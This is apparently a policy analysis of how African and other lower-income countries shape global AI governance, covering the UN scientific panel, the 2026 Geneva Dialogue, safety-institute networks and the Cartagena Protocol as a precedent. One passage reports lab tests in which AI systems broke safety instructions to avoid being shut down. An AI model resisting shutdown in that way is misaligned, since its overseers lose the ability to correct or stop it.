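The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report just before the Geneva meeting. Of the panel's 40 members, 17 come from lower-income countries, or 15 without the two from China. Eight are African, or 20% of the panel, which is slightly more than Africa's share of the world's population. Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, is co-chair with the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Some members work abroad, so counting by nationality slightly overstates the panel's local experience. For example, Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal is at Princeton University, and Rita Orji of Nigeria is at Dalhousie University in Canada.

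The panel found that models are more likely to give unsafe answers in low-resource languages, and that safeguards may not fit local habits. It gave the example of an AI scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and a local language. It also concluded that countries differ in their capacity to influence AI as well as in their access to it. Many African researchers have made similar arguments.

But a panel with African members might have reported them anyway. The panel cites three studies for its statement that AI reflects only part of the world's languages and cultures. Two panel members, Tuka Alhanai of the United Arab Emirates and Anna Korhonen of Finland, each co-wrote one of them. Expert seats let researchers bring their own evidence to governments, but here the researchers came from rich countries.

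The panel also describes dangers that poorer countries' governments rarely raise. It found no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous AI, and reported laboratory tests in which AI systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. However, the Assembly's resolution limits the panel to civilian uses of AI, so it cannot assess whether AI is making wars deadlier, one of the dangers that Abungu and colleagues feared.

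The panel reports that 118 countries, mostly in the "Global South", are not engaged in the major discussions of AI governance, a figure that has already caused some confusion. It comes from an earlier UN advisory report on seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries belonged to all of them and 118 belonged to none. The figure is a fair measure of exclusion from those initiatives, but a poor guide to who attends meetings now. At least 87 countries endorsed the Delhi declaration, and 163 sent delegations to Geneva.

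### What delegates argued in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 3,000 people attended, including over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The safety session dealt mainly with interoperability, which here means making countries' rules compatible enough that evidence from one country is useful in another.

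Pakistan's delegate objected that a few states and companies were defining safety through national institutes "in which most of the world has no voice". He accepted interoperability as long as it did not make the rules of a few binding on the rest. He argued that countries that cannot test AI themselves have to accept other people's assurances, saying "A nation cannot trust what it cannot assess." He wanted shared tools and pooled expertise to count as part of safety.

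South Africa's delegate was more conciliatory, praising existing frameworks, including the EU's AI Act, for setting a common baseline, but complained that governance is fragmented and slower than the technology. Orembo reports that someone from South Africa also demanded frameworks that reflect developing countries' realities. That demand is missing from the delegate's turn in the transcript, but the software seems to have dropped part of the speech, since one sentence begins with "Otherwise" and doesn't follow from anything before it.

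Costa Rica made the most specific proposal. Its minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, who co-chaired the session, argued that "concentration of infrastructure becomes concentration of evidence", meaning that the countries and companies with the most computers also have the most say over which risks people measure and in which languages. She proposed that governments agree before the next Dialogue on common terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documentation, compatible reports of AI incidents, and ways of testing models in many languages.

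In August, Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) recommended the proposal as a realistic first step, because the measures are technical and governments could adopt them despite geopolitical tension. But the official summary's four areas of agreement, as given in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, include none of the proposal's five items. They mention "interoperable approaches" in general terms, along with human rights, children and unequal capacity. Chatham House also warns that the Dialogue cannot bind the United States or China, and expects it to be most useful to other countries.

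Costa Rica is an imperfect example of a lower-income country, because the World Bank moved it into the high-income group in 2025. It had also helped Spain steer the 2025 resolution through the Assembly, so its influence comes partly from years of diplomatic work. The next Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, calls for similar caution. It will have co-chairs from South Korea and from Saint Kitts and Nevis, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Saint Kitts and Nevis belongs to the Group of 77 but is a high-income country.

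Among the other delegations, Bangladesh asked for binding legal obligations, while Brazil insisted on each state's right to choose its own rules. Botswana and Togo were on the speakers' list, but nobody answered when the chairs called them. Geetha Raju of the Indian Institute of Technology Madras had prepared a proposal for grassroots reporting of AI incidents but could not get a visa in time, so a colleague who also sits on the UN panel read it out for her.

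The Group of 77 (2026) made the widest-ranging statement for developing countries. It called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" and asked for permanent capacity-building, voluntary funding to pay for it, a Dialogue that arranges practical cooperation, and better coordination within the UN. It welcomed the panel's findings on concentrated computing power and unequal capacity as confirmation of its concerns, but did not mention those on deception or loss of control. Abungu and colleagues worried in 2023 that poorer countries would unite around growth and neglect frontier risks. The statement is consistent with that concern, although the group has not opposed any safety rule.

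### African membership of the institute network

Kenya was the only African member and the only lower-income country among the ten founding members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, formed in November 2024. In February 2026, Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, still described Kenya as the sole member from the "Global South", according to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026). The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom chairs it.

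Kenya's membership has had at least one practical effect, a modest change in what the institutes tested. Members test the same models with a common method, each in its own languages, and compare the results. Kiswahili was one of ten languages in a 2025 round, and it might not have been included if Kenya had stayed out. Orembo judges that Kenya still lacks the technical capacity to evaluate imported frontier systems independently. Membership therefore gives Kenya more influence over which tests others run than ability to check the results itself.

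Research groups from several lower-income countries, including India, South Africa and Brazil, launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI at the Delhi summit. Its first five projects cover tests in several languages, a classification of harms to women, guidance for governments buying AI, evaluation methods, and AI tools for health workers. Urvashi Aneja, who leads the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, argued that civil society groups can fill the gap in the many countries that will not have their own safety institute soon.

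The purchasing project may be the most useful, because governments control what they buy with or without a treaty. At the launch, Amir Banifatemi of the technology company Cognizant explained why evidence alone may not be enough: "there is no penalty of not being safe". Another founder, Balaraman Ravindran, worried that several such networks were starting at once and might compete.

The table sets out what each forum has produced so far.

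| Forum | Who took part | Effect on the text | Effect on conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delhi summit | 87 states endorsed the declaration, 12 of them African | India probably secured the companies' promise on languages | None established |
| Global South Network for Trustworthy AI | Research groups from Asia, Africa and Latin America | None yet | Five projects planned |
| UN scientific panel | 15 of 40 members from lower-income countries other than China | Findings on languages and capacity, which might have appeared anyway | The UN now assesses AI regularly |
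| Geneva Dialogue | 163 national delegations | Agreement that unequal capacity matters, but not Costa Rica's list | None established |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Kenya only | Unclear | Testing in Kiswahili |

Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay helped negotiate the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, the first binding international treaty on AI. Okolo and Raji found that no country they class as "Global Majority", including these five, had signed it by July 2025.

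### A precedent with binding rules: the Cartagena Protocol

Lower-income countries have won binding rules on a new technology before. The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety covers trade in living genetically modified organisms, such as seeds. In the 1990s a few countries developed and exported them, and many of the countries that would import them had no laws on them and few scientists to assess the risks. Developing countries secured a clause in the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity that committed its members to consider a separate agreement on such organisms.

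Negotiations began in 1996, and the African countries put forward a draft text of their own. The Group of 77 then split. Argentina, Chile and Uruguay, which exported farm goods, joined the United States, Canada and Australia in what became known as the Miami Group. Most other developing countries and China formed the Like-Minded Group, whose main spokesman was Tewolde Berhan Gebre Egziabher, the head of Ethiopia's environmental agency. The split left this group with fewer votes but with a position all its members could defend.

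Talks on the biosafety protocol were due to end in Cartagena, Colombia, in February 1999, but the Miami Group of six agricultural exporters rejected a text that most other countries would have accepted. Juan Mayr, the Colombian minister who chaired the talks, later had each of the five negotiating blocs send the same number of speakers and drew coloured balls to decide who spoke first, so the exporters could no longer dominate the discussion through the size and skill of their delegations. Meanwhile, European consumers were turning against genetically modified food, which gave the European Union a reason to move towards the developing countries' position. Governments adopted the protocol in Montreal in January 2000.

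| What the Like-Minded Group wanted | What it got |
|---|---|
| Consent before import of all modified organisms and products made from them | Consent before the first shipment of organisms meant for release, such as seeds. Grain for food and feed has looser rules, and processed products are largely exempt |
| A right to refuse when the science is uncertain | Yes |
| A right to consider social and economic effects | Yes, if they follow from effects on biodiversity and the decision respects other treaties |
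| Rules on who pays for damage | Postponed. A second treaty followed in 2010 and took effect in 2018 |

Under the consent procedure, the exporter notifies the importing country and supplies information about the organism. The importing government has 90 days to acknowledge the notice and 270 days to decide. Silence does not count as consent, so an understaffed ministry keeps its rights if it misses a deadline. The government can also require the exporter to carry out or pay for the risk assessment, which helps countries with few laboratories.

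The protocol took effect in September 2003, and more than 170 parties have joined. Uruguay was the only one of the six Miami Group countries to ratify it. Exporters in the other five are still affected, because a company shipping American seed to Kenya has to obey Kenyan import law. Many governments wrote their first biosafety laws to carry out the protocol, so it changed what those governments did and, through their laws, what foreign companies did.

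In other cases, countries limited the protocol's effect by not joining it. In 2003 the United States, Canada and Argentina challenged European restrictions on modified crops at the World Trade Organization. The judges declined to apply the protocol in their 2006 ruling because the countries bringing the case were not bound by it. Exporting countries that had joined could also delay decisions. In 2005 two of them, Brazil and New Zealand, blocked agreement on how to label grain shipments, which delayed a compromise by a year. Some critics say the caution the protocol encouraged has kept useful crops from African farmers, and that developing countries therefore won the wrong rule. Economists who put growth first make a similar complaint about AI regulation.

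A coalition of mostly poor countries won a binding text despite opposition from the United States and several other exporters, which is encouraging for AI policy. But AI is harder to stop at a border, because customs officers can hold a shipment of seeds, while a chatbot arrives over the internet. A consent procedure could work when a government or a bank buys an AI system, but it would do little about how a company trains a model. The coalition also had the European Union, a rich market, moving towards its position. And it took eleven years to get from the 1992 clause to a treaty in force, which is a very long time given how quickly AI changes.

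China sided with the importers in the 1990s, but its companies now build frontier AI while its diplomats join the Group of 77's statements. The group can agree on requests for training and money. If it asked for binding limits on developers, China might leave the common position, as Argentina did.

### Where the negotiating positions came from

Domestic debate only partly shaped the position that won in Cartagena. Tewolde and a fairly small group of officials and scientists did much of the work on it, with advice from campaign organisations such as Third World Network, based in Malaysia. Farmers' groups and environmentalists took part in some countries, but in many others few people had heard of the negotiations. Public debate among European shoppers probably affected the outcome most.

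South Africa's and Kenya's delegates to the Dialogue could not have presented the results of public consultations on their countries' draft AI policies. South Africa had withdrawn its draft ten weeks earlier, and Kenya asked for public comments on its own only two weeks afterwards.

The Group of 77's position looks like the work of diplomats and the organisations that advise them. The South Centre is an intergovernmental think tank in Geneva that supports developing countries in negotiations. Its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) also describes AI as "first and foremost a development issue". The shared phrase shows that the Group of 77 and the South Centre work from the same ideas, but not which of them used it first. Third World Network reported that two networks of civil society groups from developing countries also issued a joint statement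 before the Dialogue, calling on governments to redress injustices in how AI is developing. The networks' language is sharper than the Group of 77's, and their members are already organised campaigners.

A lack of agreed positions may matter as much as a lack of public debate. A commentator in the Gambian newspaper The Standard argues that African countries take part in AI governance but coordinate their many national efforts too little to form one continental view. The twelve African signatures in Delhi are consistent with this argument. The African Union has a common strategy, but it covers everything from skills to security and is too broad to show delegates which wording to insist on.

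Indian officials come closer to raising a domestic concern abroad, since anyone who uses a chatbot in Telugu or Odia can notice when it fails. However, specialists turned this local problem into a demand. Singh described conversations with researchers, companies and officials, but no public campaign.

Brazil offers the closest match between a public debate at home and a position abroad. Its delegate in Geneva asked for independent audits and human control over AI decisions that affect people's credit, jobs and public services. Brazilians had argued for years about an AI bill that would give people rights in such cases. The delegate may have drawn on that debate, or the speech and the debate may both have drawn on the European law and UNESCO's principles. The speech did not mention Brazil's most distinctive domestic demand, payment for the artists whose work is used to train AI.
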